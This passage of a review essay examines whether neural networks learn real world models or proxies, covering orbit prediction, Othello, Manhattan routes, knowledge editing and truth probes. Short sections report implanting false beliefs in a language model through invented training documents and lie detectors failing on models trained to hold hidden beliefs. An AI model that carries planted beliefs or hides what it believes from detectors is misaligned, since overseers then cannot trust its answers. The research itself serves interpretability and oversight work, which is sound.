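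They trained networks that could use different numbers of past positions, from the last two to the last 100. For each network they fitted linear probes to the activations at many points and recorded the best R² for two groups of quantities. The first group was the strength of the force and its x and y components. The second was the lengths of the ellipse's two semi-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and is longer for more elongated orbits.

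| Quantity read by the probe | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

As the number of positions increased, the ellipse became easier to read from the network and the force became harder to read. Liu and colleagues call the network with 100 positions Keplerian and the network with two Newtonian. But an R² of 0.9 is high, so each network also represents the other's quantities, though less precisely.

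The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, because a fit to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by that accuracy would therefore choose the ones that represent force less precisely.

An ellipse is a good basis for this task. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in their training data was an ellipse too. The ellipse can stand in for force for predicting the path of one planet around one star, but not when several bodies pull on one another. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu points out that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws still apply. Training on a wider range of physical systems might therefore favour Newton's laws even with no limit on how many past positions the network can use. Liu also suggests restricting only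 some parts of the network to recent positions.

Liu adds that people can predict the flight of a ball without using Newton's equations, so a system can have a useful world model that isn't Newtonian. This is a fair objection to treating Newton's laws as the only thing worth learning, but it doesn't support the claim that the original network had learned a concept of force, because such a concept should also help with tasks about force.

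The evidence for a Newtonian network is also limited. Every orbit that Liu and colleagues simulated had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The network could not have learned how force depends on mass, an essential part of Newton's law. A network that receives only two positions also almost has to compute the acceleration, or something close to it. The researchers used linear probes to identify the force rather than teaching the network a new task. It is still unknown whether the Newtonian network would learn to predict forces from fewer examples than the Keplerian one, though the inductive bias probe could test this.

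The results do show that the same type of network can learn a precise representation of either force or orbital shape, depending on how it receives positions and how many it receives. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore evidence about one way of training a transformer, not about transformers in general.

### Force in the frozen network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suspected that fine-tuning destroys the information it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to read the force from a late layer.

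On 50 sets of solar systems outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the force was easier to read from the network than from the positions alone. After they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force.

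To see what fine-tuning did, Internò and colleagues examined the units whose weights changed most. These units' correlation with speed and with distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while their correlation with mass hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data. The original training data covered stars of many masses, but the fine-tuning data had only one. A network can lose much of what it learned about other systems without making more errors on such data.

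This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star, but it is less convincing for the five strange formulas. Those came from a network fine-tuned on 9,000 systems, and Vafa and colleagues report drawing the star masses from the same wide range as in the original training. The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 also combines two differences. Fine-tuning changed the network's weights, and the probe apparently learned from varied systems while the fine-tuned network learned from narrow data. Fine-tuning on the probe's data would separate these two effects.

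The frozen network did not contain Newton's law in a clean form either. The best formula for the probe's readings was 0.1/r² plus a residual term, whereas Newton's law multiplies the two masses and divides by r². Another candidate formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), increases with distance. The probe also did poorly on Venus, where the correlation was about 0.4, and on Uranus, where the size of the force was wrong by about 70%.

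These results agree fairly well with those of Liu and colleagues, whose long-context network also had an imprecise representation of force. Both experiments suggest that a network can learn something about force from predicting orbits alone. But they don't show that the network uses this information to predict orbits, or that it could easily use it for something else.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In another test, Internò and colleagues used networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. A linear probe on the frozen activations predicted the explosion's internal energy with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently by teaching the network the task from scratch. This is why the inductive bias probe uses small datasets, and why a comparison with an untrained network is useful.

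### A line of positions and a game of Othello

Vafa and colleagues made that comparison in two settings with discrete states. One was the agent on a line, which can step left, step right or stay put, but cannot leave the line. The other was Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flipping each other's discs. The networks received only lists of moves, not positions or boards.

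The researchers trained transformers and four kinds of network that read a sequence step by step while updating an internal summary: RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2. After training, the networks' top predictions were always legal moves on the line and were legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

In ordinary Othello games, two lists of moves almost never lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A network could then appear to recognise boards by checking which moves it had seen. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues built the test from 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves in different orders, and used every stage of each opening.

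In each cell below, the figure before the arrow is for an untrained network with random initial weights, and the figure after it is for the trained network. Both networks received the same fine-tuning.

| Network | R-IB, line of five | D-IB, line of five | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
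| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, training improved both measures for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell slightly. The networks' scores dropped as the number of positions on the line rose from two to five.

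In Othello, D-IB fell for all five networks after training. The RNN probably improved even so, because its very high D-IB and low R-IB before training are what nearly random answers would produce. Its scores after training were 0.63 and 0.80. The transformer's result is more troubling, since training greatly reduced its D-IB and left its R-IB almost unchanged. By these measures, learning to predict Othello moves did not help the transformer generalise by board.

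But another experiment in the same paper suggests that it did learn something useful about the board. Vafa and colleagues taught the networks three new tasks that depend on the board:

| New task | Untrained transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

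The conflict may arise because the probe gives each board an arbitrary label. Counting discs depends on what is on the individual squares, so a network can benefit from partial knowledge of the board. That knowledge doesn't help with an arbitrary label, because changing one square may change the label completely.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the probe also did better on the new tasks, but their figures don't clearly support this. In their text, they combine the measures as R-IB / (1 − D-IB). Of the five trained networks, the RNN has the highest value, about 3.1, but the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. A caption gives the combined measure as R-IB / D-IB. This agrees better with the accuracies, but it gives a network a higher score for failing to distinguish states. They also report the correlations, from 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, so these don't show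 whether higher scores went with better or worse results.

The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the networks receive. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. They are therefore useful for comparing networks in the same set-up, but a single score cannot show that a network has or lacks a world model.

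### Legal moves as a proxy for the board

If the networks do not generalise by board, they must group inputs in some other way. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves were legal, since predicting the next move requires this information. Many different boards allow exactly the same moves.

To test this, they divided D-IB into two parts, one for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and one for pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. The RNN had a larger gap, 0.52 against 0.80. All five networks showed the same pattern in Othello and on the line.

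The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board from the list of moves. The reconstructed boards often had some discs wrong, but these incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

The set of legal moves fits Boge's definition of a proxy well. A network that relied only on this set could name a legal move as well as one that represented the board. But it could not reliably tell which colour has more discs, because it would give the same answer for any two boards that allow the same moves, even if a different colour has more discs on each.

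A network must compute more than the set of legal moves, though. On a line of five positions, the three in the middle all allow the same moves, but two steps to the left would take the agent off the line from the second position and not from the third. Since the trained networks always produced legal moves, they must have had information that separates these positions, even if they didn't make full use of it after fine-tuning.

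The distance between positions could also explain the gap. On the line, two positions with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average, while two with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that gave similar answers for nearby positions would show the same pattern. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways. Researchers could check this by comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares, where some pairs have the same legal moves and others don't.

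### A map of Manhattan

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a network that groups states by their legal moves but still distinguishes states within the same group. In an earlier study, Vafa and other researchers had trained the network on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. Its next move was legal 99% of the time, but the map they drew from its routes looked nothing like Manhattan, so they concluded that it had not learned the street map.

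Beckmann and colleagues computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the network's activations from visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

They also tested whether the network used these directions. At a point in a route, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's real position and added the direction for another intersection one move from the destination. If the network used the direction as the taxi's position, it should choose the move that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It did so in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

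The directions were nevertheless grouped by legal moves. Manhattan's intersections have 104 different sets of legal moves, and for 91% of intersections, the direction was closer to the average for the intersection's own set than to the average for any other. During training, the network appeared to group intersections by their legal moves first and separate them within each group later. The grouping may be useful because when the network confuses two intersections, they are usually similar, so its next move is often legal anyway.

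Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad maps to moments when the network lost track of its position, especially late in a long route and far from the destination. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, so the network's map was better than its behaviour suggested.

This weakens the argument that a network lacks a world model because it groups boards by their legal moves. It does not overturn the Othello results, since Beckmann and colleagues studied a different domain and did not teach their network a new task.

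They also compared the network trained on random walks with a transformer of the same size, trained for the same time on slightly altered shortest routes. The second network had learned much less about where it was. The researchers could read its position with 90% accuracy at only 17.1% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the first. But it represented the direction of the destination almost as well. On a fairly direct route, heading towards the destination is a good substitute for knowing exactly where one is. When the researchers forced both networks to make detours, the one trained on random walks still reached the destination 63.1% of the time, compared with only 0.2% for the other.

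## Are the expected links to other representations there?

A forced detour can show that a network has lost track of its position, but not which connection is missing. Researchers can test for a particular connection by changing one thing and checking whether everything that depends on it changes too. They have done this with the parts that make up a class of pictures, facts that follow from other facts, and statements and their negations.

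### Pictures made of known parts

It is hard to list every part that the concept "dog" should be linked to, so Lovering and Pavlick invented classes whose parts they knew. The pictures in their 2022 experiment show rectangles, ovals or polygons, with clean or fuzzy outlines, arranged horizontally, vertically or in a ring. These choices give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 classes, each with 1,000 training pictures and a made-up name. A "dax", for example, consists of ovals with clean outlines, arranged horizontally. A "slup" differs from a dax only in layout, and a "blick" differs from a dax in shape.

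The researchers used five image networks as encoders, which turn a picture into a vector. Three were pretrained on large collections, one on ImageNet and two on captioned pictures. The other two started from random weights and learned only the new classes. On top of each encoder, the researchers trained a linear classifier to name the class and linear probes to read the layout, shape and outline. They then ran four tests based on Fodor's conditions for concepts.

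| Test | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The class label follows the defining properties of the picture. | About 98% accuracy |
| Token of a type | A probe that learned "vertical" from some classes recognises it in others. | Passed, though accuracy was only around 75% when the probe had seen one class for each property |
| Modular | After the researchers remove the layout, the layout probe guesses and the other probes still work. | Mostly passed |
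| Causal | After they remove the layout, the classifier confuses a dax with a slup but not with a blick. | All five systems failed |

The first test also shows how a proxy can interfere. In one version, the researchers gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested the systems on pictures where colour no longer matched the class. Systems with pretrained encoders still chose the right label about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Even when colour matched the class in every training picture, they labelled the test pictures by shape about half the time.

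### Why the causal test failed

To remove the layout, Lovering and Pavlick trained a linear classifier to recognise it and then deleted the direction the classifier used. For a single direction w, the vector x becomes

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

Now w · x′ is zero for every picture, so that classifier gives them all the same output. The researchers can then train a new classifier on what remains and delete its direction too. They report results after one round, which removes the most prominent direction.

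After that round, the class labels still distinguished layouts far better than chance, so the labelling classifier had evidently used information about layout outside the deleted direction. If two numbers in the vector both depend on layout and a probe uses only one of them, deleting that number stops the probe from working, but the classifier can still use the other. More rounds reduced performance on everything, including the properties the researchers wanted to keep.

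This also makes the success on the modular test less impressive. The researchers trained the layout probe and the deletion on the same classes, so both probably relied on nearly the same direction. The probe's failure after the deletion therefore doesn't show that the layout was gone.

Yetman calls the general problem overdetermination. If lightning and a grease fire set a house alight at the same time, preventing one of them won't save it, although both help to burn it down. Unlike a fire, a network can be rerun on the same picture, so researchers can remove one possible cause, then the other, then both. Further rounds of deletion might have done this for the 18 classes, but the general damage made their results impossible to interpret.

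Lovering and Pavlick suggest another explanation. The encoder may combine "oval" and "horizontal" into a single representation, and the classifier may use only that combination. In that case, the parts should appear in earlier layers than the whole, and mistakes about the parts should cause mistakes about the whole. If probes identify the layout, shape and outline correctly 90%, 80% and 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the class label should be right about 65% of the time.

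The accuracies across the layers roughly fitted this pattern. But in most of the networks, the probes and the class labels were wrong on different pictures until the final layer. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a probe and a classifier that both give random answers will also disagree.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether the networks use the parts. Its tool removes only information that a linear classifier can detect, and the researchers note that a better tool might give a different result on the same representations. The label also came from a classifier that they had attached to the encoder, so the failure partly reflects that classifier, and the network's own output would be better evidence.

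### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) intervened on such an answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model Anthropic released in 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have represented Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas.

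To look for that step, the researchers replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and added corrections for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then traced which active features promoted which others, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

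In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside these two steps. Since the diagram describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model by pushing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

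In the most informative experiment, Lindsey and colleagues first repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised association between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. The swap is also better evidence than an ablation, since many kinds of damage could stop the model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output the correct capital of another state. The "California" features might still promote the word "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Researchers could rule this out by making the same swap in a prompt about the state's largest city, where the answer should become "Los Angeles".

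The researchers also tried other replacements, and the ones that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that these features fit less naturally into the steps the model was using.

The Dallas example shows that one model can use such a link, but it is unclear how often language models do. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

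In a larger experiment, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested two models on questions that describe an intermediate entity without naming it, such as "the country of citizenship of" a certain person. At the end of the description, Shi inserted the internal state that the model has when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan". The insertion raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34%, so the insertion achieved most of the possible gain. It worked in the early and middle layers but failed in late ones, apparently because the model had already begun looking up the next fact.

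### Changing one fact and checking the others

Researchers can also test links by changing a stored fact. If they edit which team a model has stored for a footballer, facts that depend on the team should change, but the player's nationality shouldn't. Researchers call the right changes positive ripple effects and the unwanted ones negative ripple effects.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, edited facts in GPT-J, an old model with 6 billion parameters, and measured two rates. The positive rate is the share of dependent facts that change to the right new value. The negative rate is the share of facts that should stay the same but that the model gets wrong only after the edit. Across five editing methods, the positive rate averaged 62.5% and the negative rate averaged 64.7%.

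The first figure is doubtful evidence that most of the expected links exist, because the second shows that the same edits also disrupted most of the facts that had no such link. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) adds that an edit can alter seemingly unrelated facts because the model happens to represent them similarly. Such a similarity looks like one of Boge's meaningless links.

But the editing method may create the connection. Many methods treat a layer as a matrix W that turns a key k, which stands for a subject, into a value Wk, which carries facts about it. The simplest way to add a change r to that value is to add Δ = r kᵀ / ‖k‖² to the matrix. Any other key can be written as k′ = ak + e, where e is at right angles to k. Its value then changes by

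Δk′ = a · r

If a is 0.5, the other subject's value receives half the change, even if the two subjects are unrelated. Huang and colleagues found more disruption when the keys of the protected facts were closer to the edited key, although this was only a correlation. More sophisticated methods try to limit this leakage. The leakage is evidence about how the model stores facts, but it doesn't show that the model would infer one fact from the other in ordinary use.

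### What follows from a 450-degree cake

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested consequences several steps away from the edited fact. One of the 24 false claims they implanted in Llama 3.3 70B was that people typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared instructing the model in its prompt, editing its weights directly, and training it on 40,000 invented documents from a world where the claim is true, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

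They asked the altered models to write software for an oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The safety and maintenance questions didn't mention the claim, but hotter ovens would affect the answers. Another language model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one.

Direct editing often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. Training on the invented documents worked much better, and its effects could extend to distantly related topics. For example, after training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

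These results are good evidence that a language model can connect a new claim with much of what it has already learned. They are weaker evidence that it infers those connections itself, because Slocum and colleagues based the documents on detailed descriptions that included some of the claim's implications. A model trained on documents about maintenance costs in a world of hotter ovens wouldn't need to infer them. Researchers could rule this out by training the model without any document that mentions a particular consequence, then testing it on that consequence.

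The new links also coexisted with old ones. The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law.

### A fact the model can state but not use

Shi's main experiment helps explain why editing a fact in a model may not change its answers to related questions. Suppose researchers train a model to say that a French woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model correctly answers a direct question about her citizenship, but it may still name the French president when asked for her country's head of state, or just say "Japan".

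Researchers call this the two-hop curse, because the question requires two facts in a row. In Shi's tests, models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and before editing they already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. They had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Shi tested them on 213 questions where the new fact was only an intermediate step:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
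|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, same chains with the original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE, which adds reasoning examples | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE, Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The unedited models answered almost half of these questions incorrectly, although they could usually recall both facts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing. It is more useful to compare the edited model with the same model before the edit.

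To find the fault, Shi examined the model's state at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". In Qwen2.5-7B, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The training had taught the model to say "Japan" without making the phrase refer to Japan.

Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name. In Qwen2.5-7B models edited with earlier methods, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The edited models still linked Japan to its head of state, but the description of the woman's country no longer reliably led to that link.

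LEGIBLE trains the missing connection by adding a term to the loss:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman, and e is the original model's state when its input is "Japan". A further term keeps the states for descriptions of other people's countries unchanged. The training includes no two-step questions.

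Shi reports that LEGIBLE did as well on the 75% of questions whose descriptive phrase never occurred in training as on the rest, so its success does not seem to depend on having trained the same descriptions that the questions contain. LEGIBLE also outperformed the unedited models, which suggests that those models often fail to use their own facts in the second step for a similar reason.

The directly trained fact closely matches Boge's definition of a proxy. The model can use it to answer questions about the woman's citizenship, but not questions that depend on what follows from her citizenship. The model's concept of Japan may still be good. If researchers had tested only the final answer, they might have attributed the failure to the wrong representation.

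The difficulty is smaller when a model can reason in words. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores revised facts in a separate memory. With step-by-step reasoning, the edited model was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method on questions with up to four steps. Shi's findings suggest that writing out the steps might help because, once the model has written "Japan", it can read the name as it would in any other text. Such a model can use the new fact, though it does so partly by reading what it has written.

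### Why truth must reverse under negation

Logic supplies some links without requiring anyone to study the subject. If "the earth orbits the sun" is true, "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false. A probe that reads truth from a language model should therefore reverse its answer when someone adds "not". If p(x) is the probability of truth that it gives a statement, then

p(x) + p(not x) = 1

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes in LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested each probe on statements about a subject left out of its training data, either scientific facts or companies, and on negated versions of such statements. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

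| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated scientific facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated scientific facts, after wider training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies, after wider training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

The wider training included the original version of every negated test statement, as well as negated statements about the other subject. The probes were therefore trained on both the relevant facts and examples of negation, but they still did only a little better than chance.

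The scores suggest that the probes responded partly to whether a statement would be true without "not". A probe that ignored the word would be wrong about the negated version of every statement it had judged correctly, so at layer 56 its accuracy on scientific facts would fall from 82.1% to about 17.9%. A probe that responded only to true statements without negation would call every negated statement false and score about 50%. The actual figure, 37.3%, lies between the two.

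### A probe that detects the word "not"

A different method, contrast-consistent search, uses the logical link in training. It needs no labels for true and false. Researchers give a probe pairs of statements, x⁺ without a negation and x⁻ with one, and minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

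Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50–57% of the time. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not". The method normalises the two groups of activations separately to prevent this, but that didn't work on these statements.

A probe that represents truth must reverse its output when a statement is negated, but a probe that only detects "not" does this too. Researchers therefore also have to check which statement in each pair the probe classifies as true.

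Levinstein and Herrmann argue that further logical constraints would not isolate truth either, because a probe might track whether most people believe a statement. On familiar facts, such a probe would give almost the same answers as one that tracks truth. But it can violate the constraint that the scores for a statement and its negation sum to 1 when the facts are less familiar. Most people have no opinion about the atomic number of scandium, so they believe neither the correct statement nor its negation, and the probe should give both a low score, with a sum far below 1. Obscure facts that the model has learned would therefore make a better test than famous ones.

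### Whether a failed probe is still informative

Yetman accepts that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, but argues that probing is still useful. If every reasonable probe fails, that is some evidence that the network carries no information about truth or anything closely correlated with it. If a probe succeeds, the network carries such information, even if only indirectly. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects.

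This is a good defence of probes as detectors of information. It doesn't help much to distinguish a concept from a proxy, because a proxy also carries information about the concept. Yetman agrees that a representation of truth must also play the right part in the network's behaviour.

Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point by comparing a probe to a man whose uncle always predicts share prices wrongly. The man can forecast accurately by reversing his uncle's predictions, but these forecasts are not his uncle's beliefs.

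### Truth directions in newer models

Levinstein and Herrmann's results could reflect a weakness in their probes or in the language model. To separate the two, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe on ordinary statements from eight models and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded, out of six, depended mainly on the model:

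| Model | Topics passed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without instruction training | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The probes did little or no better than chance on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, even on ordinary statements, so the probes hadn't created the truth direction themselves. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. The trend is clear, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a pass, so a probe needed to do only slightly better than random guessing.

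They also tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements joined by "and" or "or". All of the probes passed, with lower scores for "or" on three topics. But a proxy could pass this test perfectly. Suppose a feature only counts how many of the joined statements are true:

| | Both true | One true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "A and B" | True | False | False |
| "A or B" | True | True | False |

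The feature has a higher value on every true "and" statement than on every false one, and the same holds for "or" statements. It would therefore have an AUC of 1 on both tests without distinguishing "and" from "or". A better test would use pairs of statements, A and B, of which exactly one is true, and check whether the probe scores "A or B" above "A and B".

The result also depends on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The early layers may represent whether the basic claim is true before the model has taken "not" into account. This can't fully explain the earlier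 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used three of the last nine layers.

A feature that passes the negation test may still track some other proxy. Slocum and colleagues applied ordinary truth probes to false claims they had implanted in a model. The probes mostly classified these claims as true and the original facts as false, as a measure of the model's beliefs should. But when they trained new probes specifically to separate the implanted false claims from true statements, those probes identified most of the false claims, missing only the most plausible ones.

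Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims. One of the new probes relied partly on features that track how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found a similar limit in lie detection. When prompts made models lie, detectors that read the models' activations or output probabilities worked better on more capable models. The same detectors did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which Cooney had verified in the models' written reasoning. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

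### What each check can detect

The checks are sensitive to different faults, so a proxy that passes one may fail another.

| Check | What it can detect | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a part | A label that doesn't depend on one of its parts | A second copy of the information, or damage to other parts |
| Replace an intermediate representation | A later step that ignores the representation or uses it wrongly | Features that promote the expected answer directly |
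| Edit a stored fact | Consequences that fail to follow | An edit that teaches only the wording, or training data that already contains the consequences |
| Negate or combine statements | A reading that ignores logical form | A feature for the word "not", or one that counts true parts |

Replacement is the most demanding check of how a network uses a link, because researchers must predict a particular new answer. But they must first identify suitable features, which Lindsey and colleagues often couldn't do. Logical checks are easier to design, since the right relation between a statement and its negation is the same in every subject. But on their own, they test only what a probe can read.

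Researchers could test for these links by moving a model's activations for a statement along the supposed truth direction, from true to false. If the direction represents truth and the model uses it, the model should then treat the statement's negation as true and stop using the statement as a premise. There is no reason to expect both changes if the direction only detects the word "not".

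## Does a feature survive a change of wording, language or question format?

A direction that detects the word "not" tracks a statement's wording instead of its truth. Researchers can check any feature for this kind of proxy by rewording the input without changing its meaning. The feature should stay active if it represents the meaning, but stop responding if it detects particular words. Researchers can also run the converse test by keeping the words and removing the meaning.

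Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, illustrate both tests with backtracking, the step in reasoning where someone gives up one plan and tries another. Language models that reason in words often begin this step with "wait", so a feature for the word is easy to mistake for a feature for backtracking. The middle two sentences in this table are theirs:

| Text | Feature for backtracking | Feature for "wait" |
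|---|---|---|
| "Wait, this road is closed. We should go round." | Active | Active |
| "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." | Active | Silent |
| "Please wait by the entrance." | Silent | Active |
| "The entrance is on the left." | Silent | Silent |

Most ordinary examples resemble the first or last row, where the two features agree. Researchers need both middle rows because a feature that is always active passes the test in the second row, and a feature that is never active passes the test in the third.

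Failing these tests is evidence only against the claim that the feature represents backtracking. It doesn't make the feature faulty, since a model that writes English has to represent the word "wait" as well as the act of backtracking.

### Trigger words in text without reasoning

Several research groups have reported using sparse autoencoders to find reasoning features, usually by choosing features that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Choosing features this way therefore doesn't show whether they respond to reasoning or to the way people write it down.

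They also argue that an autoencoder's training favours the words. In their simplified model, the network's activation on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies randomly from text to text across k − 1 other directions. The penalty λ on the total size of the autoencoder's entries shrinks each entry by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

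Suppose a and b are both 1, there are 100 other directions and λ is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.25, so the entry for the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other entries have a typical size of 0.1, so nearly all of them fall below the threshold, and about 0.2% of their total squared size remains.

This explains how an autoencoder could keep the cue and lose the rest. But g averages to zero in the model, which amounts to assuming that reasoning texts share no fixed direction apart from the cue. Only experiments can show whether the network has a constant direction for reasoning itself. If it does, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps "wait".

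Ma and colleagues examined six open-weight models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. For each combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts, they took up to 100 features whose activation differed most between the reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few, typically three, into 64-token pieces of web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation.

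Their results for the three main models cover 14 combinations, or 1,400 candidate features if those chosen more than once count each time:

| Effect of inserting the words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

The share with at least a small effect ranged from 45% to 90%, depending on the combination. In two older models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the share was 43–56%, and most of the effects were small.

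The large effects are good evidence that many of these features respond to particular words. The small effects are much weaker evidence, because a real reasoning feature might also respond to "therefore" without depending on it, just as a person looking for reasoning would treat the word as a hint.

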